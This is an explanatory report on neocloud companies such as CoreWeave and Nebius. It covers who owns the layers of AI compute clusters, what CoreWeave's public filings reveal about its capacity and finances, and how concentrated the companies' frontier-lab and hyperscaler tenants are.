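# Neoclouds and the ownership of frontier AI compute

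## What is a neocloud, and who owns each part of an AI cluster?

A neocloud is a cloud company whose main business is renting out clusters of AI chips, rather than offering a general range of computing services. The chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), which developers use to train and run most AI models. Nvidia makes nearly all the GPUs that neoclouds own. A cluster is a large number of GPUs at one site, connected by a fast network so that they can work on a single job. CoreWeave, Nebius, Lambda, Crusoe, Nscale and Fluidstack are among the best-known neoclouds. They pay for their chips largely with borrowed money, and their lenders rely on a small number of long-term customer contracts. Some of the customers are frontier labs such as OpenAI, which develop the most capable AI models.

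The term "neocloud" is new and loosely defined. *Neoclouds Currently Growing by Over 200% per Year* (2025), from the market-research firm Synergy Research Group, divides neoclouds by origin into recent start-ups and crypto miners that are moving into high-performance computing. It also counts OpenAI as the largest neocloud, because its definition includes chatbot subscriptions. Yet OpenAI owns very little of the hardware it uses, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the AI computing research institute Epoch AI. OpenAI is better described as a tenant, because it rents nearly all its chips and sells what its models produce.

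A hyperscaler is one of the largest general-purpose cloud companies, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Hyperscalers also rent out GPUs, alongside a much wider range of cloud services. Large technology companies fund data centres from operating cash, while neoclouds need outside funding, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). Meta's planned Hyperion data centre is one exception, because outside investors will own part of it, according to Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership.

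The landlord owns the data-centre building and its power connection, and can earn rent without owning any GPUs. A neocloud may rent from a landlord while both competing with a hyperscaler and supplying it. In its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave names hyperscalers as its main competitors and says that several of them are also customers.

### The layers of a cluster

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is an example of divided ownership, although its chips belong to Oracle, which is not a neocloud. Crusoe developed the campus, Oracle supplied the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Oracle leases its data centres and spends most of its capital on computing equipment. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its ownership data puts Abilene at about 510,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026. This unit converts a mix of chips into the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs with the same peak computing rate.

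Land and electricity are the bottom layer of any AI cluster. A utility delivers the power, and the site's developer usually secures the grid connection. CoreWeave warned investors that utilities, grid operators and regulators can attach conditions to a power supply, including obligations to procure generation or post collateral. The industry also measures its size in power. Active power is the electricity capacity already serving an operator's clusters, while contracted power is the larger amount the operator has secured for present and future use.

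The landlord leases the building to the neocloud, which typically looks for a "powered shell", a structure with electricity in which it can install its own equipment. CoreWeave's existing data centres at the end of 2025 were in leased buildings, and the company acknowledged that it might not control their generators and fuel tanks. In a power cut, it could depend on the landlord as well as the utility to restore supply. A landlord's neglect can therefore stop a cluster, even though the landlord has no part in running the machines.

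Title is hardest to establish for the chips. Nvidia often sells GPUs through manufacturers that build them into servers for the final buyer. The chIps' owner is the legal entity that holds title, which in a neocloud is often a special-purpose vehicle, a subsidiary that the parent creates to hold certain assets and debts apart from its own. Public estimates of ownership rarely identify that entity. Epoch AI assigns chips to companies informally, without strict legal or financial criteria, and cautions against using its figures to work out a company's assets. For instance, it assigns the Colossus 2 data centre to the AI developer xAI, although outside investors own part of it. A statement that CoreWeave owns certain chips may therefore be right about who controls them but wrong about which legal entity holds title.

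Inside the cluster, network switches and cables carry data between racks of GPUs. Nvidia also supplies much of this equipment for CoreWeave's clusters. CoreWeave runs its own backbone between sites across North America and Europe, and customers can connect to it directly at up to 400 gigabits per second.

The operator, usually the neocloud, controls access to the cluster through the operating software that runs on top of the hardware. CoreWeave's system assigns machines to customers, schedules their work, watches for failing parts and keeps an audit history. Customers often run on "bare metal", meaning their software runs on the GPU server without a layer of virtual machines, while separate processors enforce the boundary between tenants. CoreWeave says its monitoring gives customers a live view of how GPUs, network and storage behave. These data describe the condition of the machines and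 need not reveal what model a tenant is training or what the model can do.

The tenant gets access to the cluster through a service contract. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts, which means they pay for the reserved capacity whether or not they use it. At the end of 2025, the average committed contract was about five years long. CoreWeave also sells capacity on demand.

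The tenant may not be the end user. Epoch AI reports that Microsoft acquires some compute from neoclouds and rents it to its own customers. Such a customer may in turn serve a model to millions of people, but the neocloud has a direct contract only with Microsoft.

### Six firms on the same scheme

CoreWeave is the largest of the six. CoreWeave (2026) reported more than 1.7 gigawatts (GW) of active power on 30 September 2026 and more than 4.6 GW of contracted power. Nebius, based in Amsterdam, reported 4 GW of contracted power in its third-quarter results and was aiming for 5 GW by the end of the year, according to the Russian technology site ServerNews in *+571 % к выручке за год* (2026). Contracted power includes sites where no GPU is running yet, and part of the space Nebius rents in other companies' data centres has been delayed until 2027.

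| Firm | Owns buildings | Owns chips | Operates clusters | Resells others' capacity | Size and date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Mostly leases; has begun to build its own | Yes | Yes | Chiefly rents out its own fleet | Over 1.7 GW active, over 4.6 GW contracted (30 September 2026) |
| Nebius | Uses some third-party sites | In part; partners fund some capacity | Yes | Supplies its platform for partner-funded capacity | 4 GW contracted (third-quarter 2026 results) |
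| Lambda | Not reported | Yes; amount not reported | Yes | Not reported | Among Synergy's five leading neoclouds (October 2025) |
| Crusoe | Develops sites, as at Abilene | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | Among Synergy's five leading neoclouds (October 2025) |
| Nscale | Not reported | Yes; amount not reported | Yes | Not reported | In Synergy's "long tail" of smaller or newer firms (October 2025) |
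| Fluidstack | Not reported | Not reported | Yes | Not reported | In Synergy's "long tail" of smaller or newer firms (October 2025) |

"Not reported" means that neither Epoch AI nor Synergy gives the fact. Epoch AI lists Lambda and Nscale among important compute owners but gives no count for either. Synergy classifies the four lower firms as GPU cloud platforms, which is why they are called operators here, but its revenue ranking does not show what they own.

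Epoch AI relayed a third-party estimate, which CoreWeave had also cited, that in early 2026 CoreWeave was larger than the next 15 neoclouds in the United States and Europe combined. By that autumn, Nebius had contracted for nearly as much power as CoreWeave. The estimate may still hold for clusters already running, but it is a poor guide to the capacity on order.

### Why similar products rest on different assets

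A customer who rents a thousand GPUs for a year gets much the same service whether the neocloud owns the building, leases it, or runs machines that a partner paid for. Neoclouds differ in what they could obtain quickly and how much capital they could raise.

Leasing a building saves the time and money of constructing one, but it means depending on someone else's schedule. In the third quarter of 2025, delays at one facility held up CoreWeave's service to a customer. According to the financial site Parameter, CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, blamed a shortage of powered shells rather than electricity. The customer agreed to move the end date of its contract so that the deal kept its full value. By then, CoreWeave was building its own site in Pennsylvania to rely less on outside developers.

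A neocloud that expands quickly must borrow heavily and have its data centres ready at almost the same time as its chips arrive. Epoch AI assumes that each GPU costs at least $30,000 to $40,000, and points out that a neocloud which bought a full quarter's supply before its data centre was ready would have billions of dollars of equipment in storage. CoreWeave added 260 megawatts (MW) in the last quarter of 2025 alone, enough for more than 100,000 recent GPUs.

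Nebius has shifted part of that burden to others. Under what it calls an asset-light model, partners fund the computing capacity and Nebius provides the design and the cloud platform. Zacks Equity Research's *NBIS Q3 Earnings Beat Estimates on AI Cloud Growth, Asset-Light Gains* (2026) put the income from the first phase at roughly $325 million, about a third of Nebius's revenue for the quarter, and classed it as nonrecurring. Such revenue pays for know-how and software, so it cannot be used to estimate how many GPUs Nebius owns, whereas CoreWeave's rental income might give a rough estimate of CoreWeave's GPUs.

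Neoclouds also differ partly because they began as different kinds of business. A crypto miner that turns to AI already has sites with large electricity supplies but has to acquire GPUs, software and customers, while a start-up that began with software lacks such sites.

### How the category grew after 2022

CoreWeave ordered $100 million of H100s in the summer of 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, and made them available to customers in the first quarter of 2023. Demand then exceeded supply, and having the chips mattered more than offering a broad range of cloud services. CoreWeave grew from 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022 to 250,000 two years later, according to Epoch AI. Hyperscalers pay about 5 to 10 per cent less for Nvidia servers than neoclouds do, according to figures from the research firm SemiAnalysis cited by Epoch AI, but at least some neoclouds get the same early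 access to new chips.

The hyperscalers themselves became customers. Microsoft rents from neoclouds, and Meta has signed cloud deals with both Google and CoreWeave. The usual explanation is that even these companies ran short of sites with power, which fits Synergy founder Jeremy Duke's remark in October 2025 that cloud providers of all types were struggling to match supply with demand. They probably also rent because it gives them capacity without the outlay on chips. The industry disagrees about what is in short supply. Intrator said in late 2025 that it was finished buildings, while Global Data Center Hub still named power as the bottleneck a year later.

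Take-or-pay contracts gave small companies a way to finance GPUs by the hundred thousand. A neocloud signs a tenant for several years, borrows against the promised payments, buys the chips and repays the loan as the tenant pays. CoreWeave describes this kind of debt, secured by particular assets and supported by customer contracts, as its main source of infrastructure financing.

By autumn 2026 tenants were also supplying capital directly. Nebius said that advance payments on contracts signed in the third quarter more than covered the associated capital spending, according to CNA's *Nebius beats quarterly revenue estimates on strong AI demand* (2026). The same report said that Nebius had lost more than a third of its market value in October, as investors worried about CoreWeave's debts and whether neoclouds could keep raising money.

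### The neocloud share of AI compute

Epoch AI estimates that the five largest hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Meta) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent in the first quarter of 2024. This group is wider than the general-purpose clouds because it includes Meta, which has no cloud division. The estimate covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, counted in H100-equivalents. Google alone held about a quarter of the total, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

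Epoch AI publishes no single figure for neoclouds. It estimates that CoreWeave had 852,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, including chips awaiting installation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts all AI compute sold by that date at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, so CoreWeave held about 4 per cent. Epoch AI groups the other neoclouds with the remaining owners. Among Nvidia chips alone, it estimates that the five hyperscalers own around 60 per cent and xAI at least 3 per cent. It counts CoreWeave separately and attributes roughly a quarter to everyone else, and neoclouds "may own a majority" of that quarter.

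Neoclouds, including CoreWeave, held roughly 13 to 21 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, if they owned between half and all of the compute not held by hyperscalers, Chinese companies, CoreWeave or xAI. That remainder is about 17 per cent of the world total, after subtracting the hyperscalers' 71 per cent, Chinese companies' 5 per cent or so, and the shares of CoreWeave and xAI. The top of the range is certainly too high, because the remainder also includes Tesla, national laboratories and businesses that buy their own GPUs. The bottom assumes that neoclouds own at least half of the remainder, which is possible but not established.

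Some chips in the remainder may also have changed owners. Epoch AI separately estimates that between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached mainland China in 2024 and 2025 in breach of US export controls, and most of them appear to have passed through server assemblers or smaller cloud companies in Asia. "Sovereign AI", Nvidia's name for projects promoted by governments outside the United States, made up about 15 per cent of its data-centre revenue in 2025. Neoclouds own many of these projects, so this share overlaps with theirs.

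Rented capacity can also be counted twice. Epoch AI credits a chip to the cloud company that provides it, not to the company that rents it. If Microsoft rents a cluster from a neocloud and rents it out to a lab, the cluster appears once, under the neocloud. Adding the capacity Microsoft offers its customers to the capacity the neocloud reports would count the cluster twice. Because hyperscalers rent from neoclouds, they can use more compute than their 71 per cent share of ownership, and neoclouds have less to offer independent customers than their own share suggests.

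All these figures count chips that manufacturers have delivered, including some not yet in use. Epoch AI calculates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if installation lags delivery by one quarter, or about 12 million if it lags by two. CoreWeave's installed fleet of about 781,000 would be 5 to 6.5 per cent of that total.

The shares may have changed since. Nvidia attributed its growth in the quarter ending in January 2026 mainly to customers other than the hyperscalers, and CoreWeave doubled its active power in the first nine months of the year. But the hyperscalers were also expanding during those months, and a neocloud can double in size without getting much closer to them in size.

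## What do CoreWeave's public filings show about frontier compute?

CoreWeave listed on Nasdaq in March 2025 and has since had to publish regular figures on its size, contracts, debts and shareholders. These filings are probably the best public evidence of how much capacity a neocloud runs. They contain good data on electricity and finances, but readers have to estimate the number of chips, and there is very little information on how tenants use them.

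### What the law makes a listed company publish

A company that wants to sell shares to the US public must first register them with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. The registration form, called an S-1, contains the prospectus, which describes the company's business, risks, main shareholders and accounts. The SEC can ask for changes, but CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, dated 27 March 2025, includes the standard warning that no regulator has vouched for its accuracy and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. Investors' main protection is that they can sue if a prospectus misstates or omits a material fact.

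Since its listing, CoreWeave has had to report regularly under the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. It files an annual report (Form 10-K) with audited accounts, quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with unaudited accounts, and a current report (Form 8-K) when certain major events occur. An SEC rule, Regulation FD, bars companies from giving important information to favoured investors before everyone else. To comply, CoreWeave tells investors to watch its X, Instagram and LinkedIn accounts as well as its filings.

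Most of these duties depend on whether a fact is material, which roughly means that a reasonable investor would consider it important. A delayed data centre is material if it delays a lot of revenue. The purpose of a training run usually isn't material, because the tenant pays the same whatever it trains. The law also doesn't specifically require a GPU count. CoreWeave gave one in its prospectus, but the business description in its 2025 annual report gives only the number of data centres and their power. The auditor's opinion covers the financial statements, not these figures.

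### Power, revenue and backlog

CoreWeave's active power grew about 24-fold between the end of 2023 and September 2026. The figures below for dates up to the end of 2025 come from CoreWeave's prospectus and annual report. Those for 2026 come from two other CoreWeave documents, the investor graphic *2Q26 Results* (2026) and the earnings release *Disciplined Growth at Scale Drives Record Third Quarter Revenue and Expanding Margins* (2026). The last column uses two measures of future revenue, backlog and the narrower "remaining performance obligations" (RPO).

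| Date | Data centres | Active power | Revenue | Future revenue under contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 10 | About 70 MW | $229 million (year) | $9.9 billion RPO |
| End of 2024 | 32 | About 360 MW | $1.9 billion (year) | $15.1 billion RPO |
| End of 2025 | 43 | Over 850 MW | $5.1 billion (year) | $60.7 billion RPO; $66.8 billion backlog |
| 30 June 2026 | 51 | Over 1.5 GW | $2.6 billion (quarter) | $104.2 billion backlog |
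| 30 September 2026 | Not stated | Over 1.7 GW | $3.66 billion (quarter) | $132.5 billion backlog |

The number of data centres is a weak measure of CoreWeave's size. The company counts any data centre, or part of one, where it receives active power, so a few rooms in a shared building can count the same as a whole campus. Average power per site rose from 7 MW at the end of 2023 to about 29 MW in mid-2026. At the end of 2024, 28 of the 32 sites were in the United States, two were in Britain, and Sweden and Spain had one each, according to Futuriom's *CoreWeave IPO Filing Offers a Glimpse Inside* (2025). By September 2026, CoreWeave had more than 1.3 GW of contracted power abroad, over a quarter of its total, including some in India and Indonesia.

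Remaining performance obligations (RPO), an accounting measure that companies report in the notes to their accounts, cover services that customers have committed to buy and CoreWeave has not yet delivered, whether or not it has billed for them. Backlog adds other amounts that CoreWeave estimates it will earn under committed contracts. These amounts made up $6.1 billion, or about 9 per cent, of the backlog at the end of 2025. CoreWeave earns the money counted in either measure only if it delivers the capacity and keeps it available.

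CoreWeave has good reason to emphasise its backlog, the larger number. Before its results for the third quarter of 2025, Wall Street had set a backlog of $50 billion as a benchmark, according to Gerut (2025). Backlog can also rise quickly without CoreWeave adding any machines. It grew by $28.3 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and CoreWeave had already announced more than $25 billion of net new commitments from early in that quarter.

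A rough calculation suggests that at least $50 billion of CoreWeave's $132.5 billion backlog depended on equipment it had yet to bring into service. Revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was equivalent to $14.6 billion a year. If every running contract had a full five years left, the average contract length at the end of 2025, existing capacity would account for about $73 billion of the backlog. Many contracts are already partly used up, so the actual amount is probably lower. The estimate is rough because prices and contract lengths vary.

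Revenue is a better guide to capacity already in use, but prices affect it too. CoreWeave's executives said they had raised prices across their products by 25 per cent in July 2026 and by another 10 per cent later in the quarter, according to International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026). Revenue rose by about 42 per cent from the second quarter to the third, while active power rose by roughly 13 per cent. Some of the difference probably came from machines that started up late in the second quarter and earned revenue for all of the third. Higher prices may explain some of the rest, so the 42 per cent is not a measure of growth in compute.

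CoreWeave also loses money as it grows. RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026) reports revenue of $8.3 billion and a net loss of $2.1 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Interest is a large part of the reason. In the third quarter, it was four times the company's operating income.

### Estimating the number of chips

CoreWeave reported that more than 250,000 GPUs were running on more than 360 MW of active power at the end of 2024. Dividing one by the other gives an average for each GPU:

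360,000 kW ÷ 250,000 GPUs = 1.44 kW per GPU

CoreWeave's power capacity per GPU is more than the chip itself uses because it includes a share of the power for processors, storage, networking and cooling, and any spare capacity at the sites. Most of the GPUs were Hopper models, the generation that includes the H100, according to CRN's *Seven Things To Know About CoreWeave’s S-1*.

At the same ratio, the 1.7 GW active in September 2026 would support about 1.2 million GPUs. But newer equipment probably needs more power per GPU. CoreWeave says the industry is moving towards denser racks that need more power and cooling. If the fleet average had risen to 2 kW per GPU, 1.7 GW would support 850,000 GPUs. A reasonable range is therefore 850,000 to 1.2 million GPUs.

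The bottom of that range is probably too low, because it applies the higher figure to the old machines as well. Many of those still seem to be in use, since CoreWeave said rents for its older Ampere and Hopper chips had risen by 30 to 50 per cent in a single quarter, according to Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026). If the original 250,000 GPUs still run on 360 MW and everything added since needs 2 kW per GPU, the additional 1,340 MW would support 670,000 GPUs, for a total of about 920,000. At 2.5 kW per new GPU, the total would be just under 790,000.

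All these estimates assume that CoreWeave fills its powered space about as fully as it did in 2024. If it had more empty racks in September 2026, perhaps because it was adding sites quickly, the true number is lower. But the company also rounds its power figures down to "more than" some amount, which makes the estimates slightly too low.

Epoch AI estimates that CoreWeave had about 781,000 H100-equivalents installed at the end of 2025. CoreWeave's active power was then just over 850 MW, enough for 425,000 to 590,000 physical GPUs at 1.44 to 2 kW each. To match Epoch AI's estimate, the average GPU would have to be worth 1.3 to 1.8 H100s, which is plausible for a fleet that mixes Hopper chips with faster, newer ones. This is not a fully independent check, since Epoch AI probably also used CoreWeave's disclosures.

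GPU counts become less useful as the chips improve. In the third quarter of 2026 CoreWeave brought its first racks of Vera Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, into service. It said the first customer's workload produced tokens (the units of text a model handles) 4.8 times as fast as on the earlier GB200 system. This is a supplier's claim about one workload, and other jobs may gain much less. Still, a site that replaced its Hopper chips with these racks could do far more work with fewer GPUs, and its capacity in megawatts alone would not show the change.

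Investors use the same data to judge the business. The short seller Jim Chanos calculated that CoreWeave earned $9.2 million a year per active megawatt in the third quarter, down from a year earlier. Dividing annualised revenue of $14.6 billion by average active power of 1.6 GW reproduces his figure. At 1.44 to 2 kW per GPU, that is roughly $1.50 to $2.10 per GPU per hour. Tenants paid more than this on average if some machines had power but were not yet earning revenue.

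### Who controls the company and its sites

Three co-founders, Michael Intrator (the chief executive), Brian Venturo and Brannin McBee, control CoreWeave through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Class A shares, which trade on Nasdaq, carry one. The three held 83 per cent of the votes before the share sale, according to Fortune (2025). CoreWeave expected them to hold 79.9 per cent immediately afterwards, including 37.5 per cent for Intrator.

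The founders' share of the votes has probably fallen since. Class B shares carried about 72 per cent of the votes at the end of January 2026, based on the share counts in CoreWeave's annual report, and about 69 per cent on 30 April, based on those in its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter. On that later date they made up only 18 per cent of all shares. These percentages only approximate the founders' share of the votes, because other people may own some Class B shares and the founders may own Class A shares. CoreWeave has been issuing new Class A shares, including about 23 million that Nvidia bought in January. But if the three founders vote together, they can probably still elect the board and block a takeover.

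CoreWeave leases nearly all of its data centers. It told investors that it does "not control the operation of these third-party facilities", and it repeated the warning in its report for the first quarter of 2026. It also says it has limited experience developing its own sites, such as the one it is building through a joint venture in Kenilworth, New Jersey.

CoreWeave's balance sheet gives some idea of how much the company depends on landlords. At 31 March 2026 it recorded $36.4 billion of property and equipment, a category in which CoreWeave spends mainly on servers and networks. It recorded another $10.2 billion for the right to use property under operating leases, up from $8.2 billion three months earlier. The lease figure excludes leases that CoreWeave has signed but that have not yet begun, so the balance sheet understates its future dependence on landlords.

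### The weaknesses in its accounting controls

CoreWeave has told investors that it has "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting. The term means there is a reasonable possibility that the company would not prevent or catch a significant error in its accounts in time. It does not mean that anyone has found such an error.

CoreWeave had not reported fixing the weaknesses by its first-quarter report for 2026, which still listed its ability to fix them as an uncertainty. Its annual report for 2025 also did not include an auditor's opinion on the controls. SEC rules normally let a newly listed company wait until its second annual report to include that opinion. For CoreWeave, that is the report for 2026, due in early 2027. Until then, investors have to rely largely on the company's own account of any fixes.

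The weaknesses mainly affect how much to trust the financial figures, including RPO. They don't justify dismissing the whole series, because an auditor has examined the annual accounts and CoreWeave could be sued for misleading investors. The quarterly figures for 2026 have had less outside scrutiny.

### What the filings leave out

CoreWeave does not have to report which models its tenants train or where they train them. It named OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and several other customers in its prospectus, and said in its annual report that nine of the ten leading model providers use its cloud, but neither statement links a customer to a building. It also announced that Cognition, an AI company, was the first to run production work on its Vera Rubin racks, but did not say where the racks were or which model was running on them.

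CoreWeave's filings also name only its direct customers. If a lab rented some capacity directly and some through Microsoft, it would appear in the filings only for the capacity it rented directly, so adding up its disclosed contracts would underestimate its use of CoreWeave's machines.

CoreWeave's filings sometimes don't name even the direct tenant. Its 2026 quarterly report describes a March 2025 agreement with "a strategic customer", to which CoreWeave issued 9 million shares worth $350 million. The customer was almost certainly OpenAI, because CoreWeave's March 2025 prospectus describes a newly signed contract with OpenAI. Readers can identify the customer only by comparing these two documents, published a year apart.

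A listed company must file the contracts on which its business substantially depends, but SEC rules let it black out terms that are not material to investors and that it treats as confidential. Companies often remove prices, technical specifications and delivery terms. The public copy may also omit a clause on suspending service, which may matter more than the contract's total value to someone trying to establish who could interrupt a training run.

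Other companies' disclosures can fill some of the gaps. Core Scientific, a bitcoin miner that had become one of CoreWeave's landlords, published a construction schedule. Blockspace's *Cloud computing startup CoreWeave guns for public markets* reports, based on that schedule, that Core Scientific was to supply 590 MW from six sites, about 45 per cent of the power CoreWeave had under contract at the end of 2024. Core Scientific planned to complete 250 MW by the end of 2025 and the rest a year later. Such a schedule shows where a neocloud expects to grow but does not identify the tenants.

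### Lambda and Crusoe

Outsiders know much less about Lambda and Crusoe. A company with no publicly traded securities generally does not have to publish audited accounts, a backlog or a list of its main shareholders. It may announce a funding round or a new site, but it chooses which figures to release and can stop at any time. Its lenders may receive detailed reports under their loan agreements, but the public has no right to see them.

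Even the Abilene campus does not show how many chips Crusoe owns, because Oracle owns the chips there. An estimate like the one for CoreWeave would require, for either company, its active power and at least one reliable count of its GPUs.

A stock-market listing would change this. The SEC lets companies submit a draft registration for confidential review, so either firm could begin the process before outsiders knew of it. The firm would have to make the filing public before selling shares, and investors would then see audited accounts, the main shareholders and the largest risks. The filing would probably still leave out most of what CoreWeave's leaves out, because the same materiality test would apply.

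## Who rents neocloud capacity, and how concentrated are the tenants?

A few large technology companies and AI labs rent most of CoreWeave's capacity. Microsoft supplied 62 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2024. It supplied about 67 per cent in 2025, when no other customer reached 10 per cent, according to CoreWeave's *Form 10-K*. By the third quarter of 2026, the largest customer's share had fallen to 30 per cent, according to *Customer Concentration, Explained* (Sean, 2026). Nebius's largest customer supplied 33 per cent of its revenue in the same quarter.

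### Why revenue and backlog gave different answers

CoreWeave told shareholders that its largest customer's share of the backlog fell from 85 per cent to no more than 35 per cent during 2025. Yet Microsoft's share of revenue rose that year. The two measures diverged because a new contract adds its committed value to the backlog on signing but brings in revenue only once CoreWeave delivers the machines. CoreWeave had yet to deliver most of the capacity in the large contracts that OpenAI and Meta signed in 2025.

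The customer that made up 85 per cent of CoreWeave's backlog at the start of 2025 was almost certainly Microsoft. Its share of that $15 billion backlog would have been about $12.8 billion, and it paid CoreWeave about $3.4 billion during the year. If Microsoft signed nothing new, roughly $9.4 billion remained at the end of 2025, or 14 per cent of the $66.8 billion backlog. Microsoft's share could therefore have fallen from 85 to 14 per cent without Microsoft renting any less.

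The revenue figures began to catch up in 2026. CoreWeave identifies its largest customers by letter instead of name. The dollar amounts below are each customer's share of revenue multiplied by CoreWeave's total revenue for the quarter.

| Quarter | Customer A | Customer B |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 67% (about $915 million) | Under 10% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 45% (about $935 million) | 20% (about $416 million) |
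| Second quarter of 2026 | 36% (about $927 million) | 26% (about $670 million) |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 24% (about $879 million) | 30% (about $1,098 million) |

CoreWeave's Customer A was very probably the same company throughout the first nine months of 2026, and so was Customer B. Sean declines to treat Customer A as a single company because CoreWeave warns that a letter may refer to a different customer from one period to the next. But CoreWeave also reported that A supplied 33 per cent of its $8.3 billion revenue for those nine months. That is $2.74 billion, the same as the total of A's three quarterly amounts. B's quarterly amounts also add up to its nine-month figure, allowing for rounding.

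Customer A in 2025 must be Microsoft, the only customer that provided more than 10 per cent of CoreWeave's revenue that year. A is probably still Microsoft in 2026, because its payments were very close to Microsoft's in 2025. If so, Microsoft was paying CoreWeave nearly as much in September 2026 as a year earlier, and its share fell because CoreWeave's total revenue had grown 2.7 times. Customer B's payments grew more than 2.6 times in two quarters. CoreWeave does not identify B, which could be OpenAI or Meta.

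Unpaid bills are another measure of dependence. At the end of March 2026, a third customer accounted for 22 per cent of the money customers owed CoreWeave, but less than 10 per cent of the quarter's revenue (CoreWeave, 2026). A late payment by that customer would have hurt CoreWeave more than the customer's share of revenue suggests.

### Measuring concentration

The Herfindahl index is the sum of all the customers' squared percentage shares, so it runs from nearly zero, for a company with many tiny customers, to 10,000, for a company with only one. Squaring gives large customers more weight.

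At the start of 2025, the 85 per cent customer alone gave CoreWeave's backlog an index of 85² = 7,225. The remaining 15 per cent could add at most 225, if it all came from one other customer. At the end of the year, no customer had more than 35 per cent. The highest possible index under that limit comes from two customers with 35 per cent each and a third with 30 per cent:

35² + 35² + 30² = 1,225 + 1,225 + 900 = 3,350

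The backlog's index therefore fell by more than half in a year. It could have been as low as about 1,225 if one customer held 35 per cent and all the others were very small.

The index for revenue fell later, from at least 4,489 in 2025 (the square of Microsoft's 67 per cent share) to between roughly 1,500 and 1,900 in the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, the two largest customers contributed 30² + 24² = 1,476, and the others, each below 10 per cent, could have added about 440 at most. Under the 2023 merger guidelines of the US competition authorities, a market is highly concentrated above 1,800. That threshold applies to sellers in a market, so it is only a loose guide to one company's customers.

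The index gives equal weight to equally large commitments from Meta and from a loss-making lab. Customers with investment-grade credit ratings made up more than 60 per cent of CoreWeave's backlog in the third quarter of 2025, according to Alpha Spread (2025). The remainder, less than 40 per cent, came from customers with lower ratings or none.

The index also doesn't measure how long each contract lasts. At the end of March 2026, CoreWeave expected to recognise 36 per cent of its remaining performance obligations as revenue within two years, another 39 per cent in the two years after that, and the remaining 25 per cent in years five to seven. A tenant with a modest share of today's revenue may account for most of the revenue in those later years.

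### The same tenants at several neoclouds

Each neocloud can reduce its dependence on one tenant by signing another, but neoclouds are mostly signing the same few companies. The contract values below were reported when the contracts were announced and omit any later changes. Asianet Newsable's *CRWV Stock Rallies 13% After-Hours* (2026) reports CoreWeave's 2026 agreements with Meta and Anthropic, as well as its agreement with Jane Street.

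| Tenant | Neocloud | Announced | Value | Term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | March 2025 | Up to $11.9 billion | About five years |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | May 2025 | Up to $4 billion | To April 2029 |
| OpenAI | CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to $6.5 billion | To May 2031 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | September 2025 | Up to $14.2 billion | To December 2031 |
| Meta | CoreWeave | Second quarter of 2026 | $21 billion more | To 2032 |
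| Anthropic | CoreWeave | Second quarter of 2026 | Not disclosed | Several years |
| Jane Street | CoreWeave | First half of 2026 | $6 billion | Not disclosed |
| Microsoft | Nebius | September 2025 | $17.4 billion, with an option to reach $19.4 billion | To 2031 |
| Meta | Nebius | November 2025 | About $3 billion | Five years |
| Meta | Nebius | March 2026 | Up to about $27 billion | Five years |
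| Microsoft | IREN | November 2025 | About $9.7 billion | Five years |
| Microsoft | Lambda | November 2025 | Several billion dollars; exact value not disclosed | Several years |
| Microsoft | Nscale | October 2025 | Not disclosed; about 200,000 GPUs | Not disclosed |

IREN is a bitcoin miner that has moved into AI computing. Jane Street, a trading firm, is the only tenant in the table that is neither a hyperscaler nor a developer of frontier models. It also invested $1 billion in CoreWeave, as CoreWeave (2026) announced with its second-quarter results.

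Meta's four contracts add up to as much as $65 billion, more than any other tenant's disclosed total. Microsoft's contracts with Nebius and IREN come to about $27 billion, and its agreements with Lambda and Nscale would add to that. If either company rented less, several neoclouds would lose business at the same time, a risk that an index for one neocloud cannot measure.

OpenAI's order of September 2025 for $6.5 billion is the last part of the often-quoted total of $22.4 billion. The total also includes the contract for $11.9 billion from March and the one for $4 billion from May:

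$11.9 billion + $4 billion + $6.5 billion = $22.4 billion

The total is the most OpenAI might pay over the life of the contracts, so it is larger than OpenAI's share of CoreWeave's backlog at any one time. That backlog was a little over $55 billion at the end of September 2025, and no customer held more than 35 per cent of it (CoreWeave, 2025). OpenAI's share was therefore at most about $19.5 billion. The roughly $3 billion gap probably includes capacity OpenAI had already used and amounts it had not firmly committed to. OpenAI's total may have grown since then, because CoreWeave listed it among the customers that expanded their relationship in the third quarter of 2026.

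Anthropic's use of neoclouds is harder to measure. The value of its contract with CoreWeave has not been published. In November 2025 it announced a $50 billion plan to build data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack. That sum is planned investment in infrastructure, so it cannot be compared with the rent OpenAI or Meta has promised CoreWeave.

### When a hyperscaler stands between the neocloud and the lab

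A frontier lab can also use a neocloud's chips through a hyperscaler's cloud service. In June 2025, Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that CoreWeave would supply capacity to Google, which would sell it to OpenAI.

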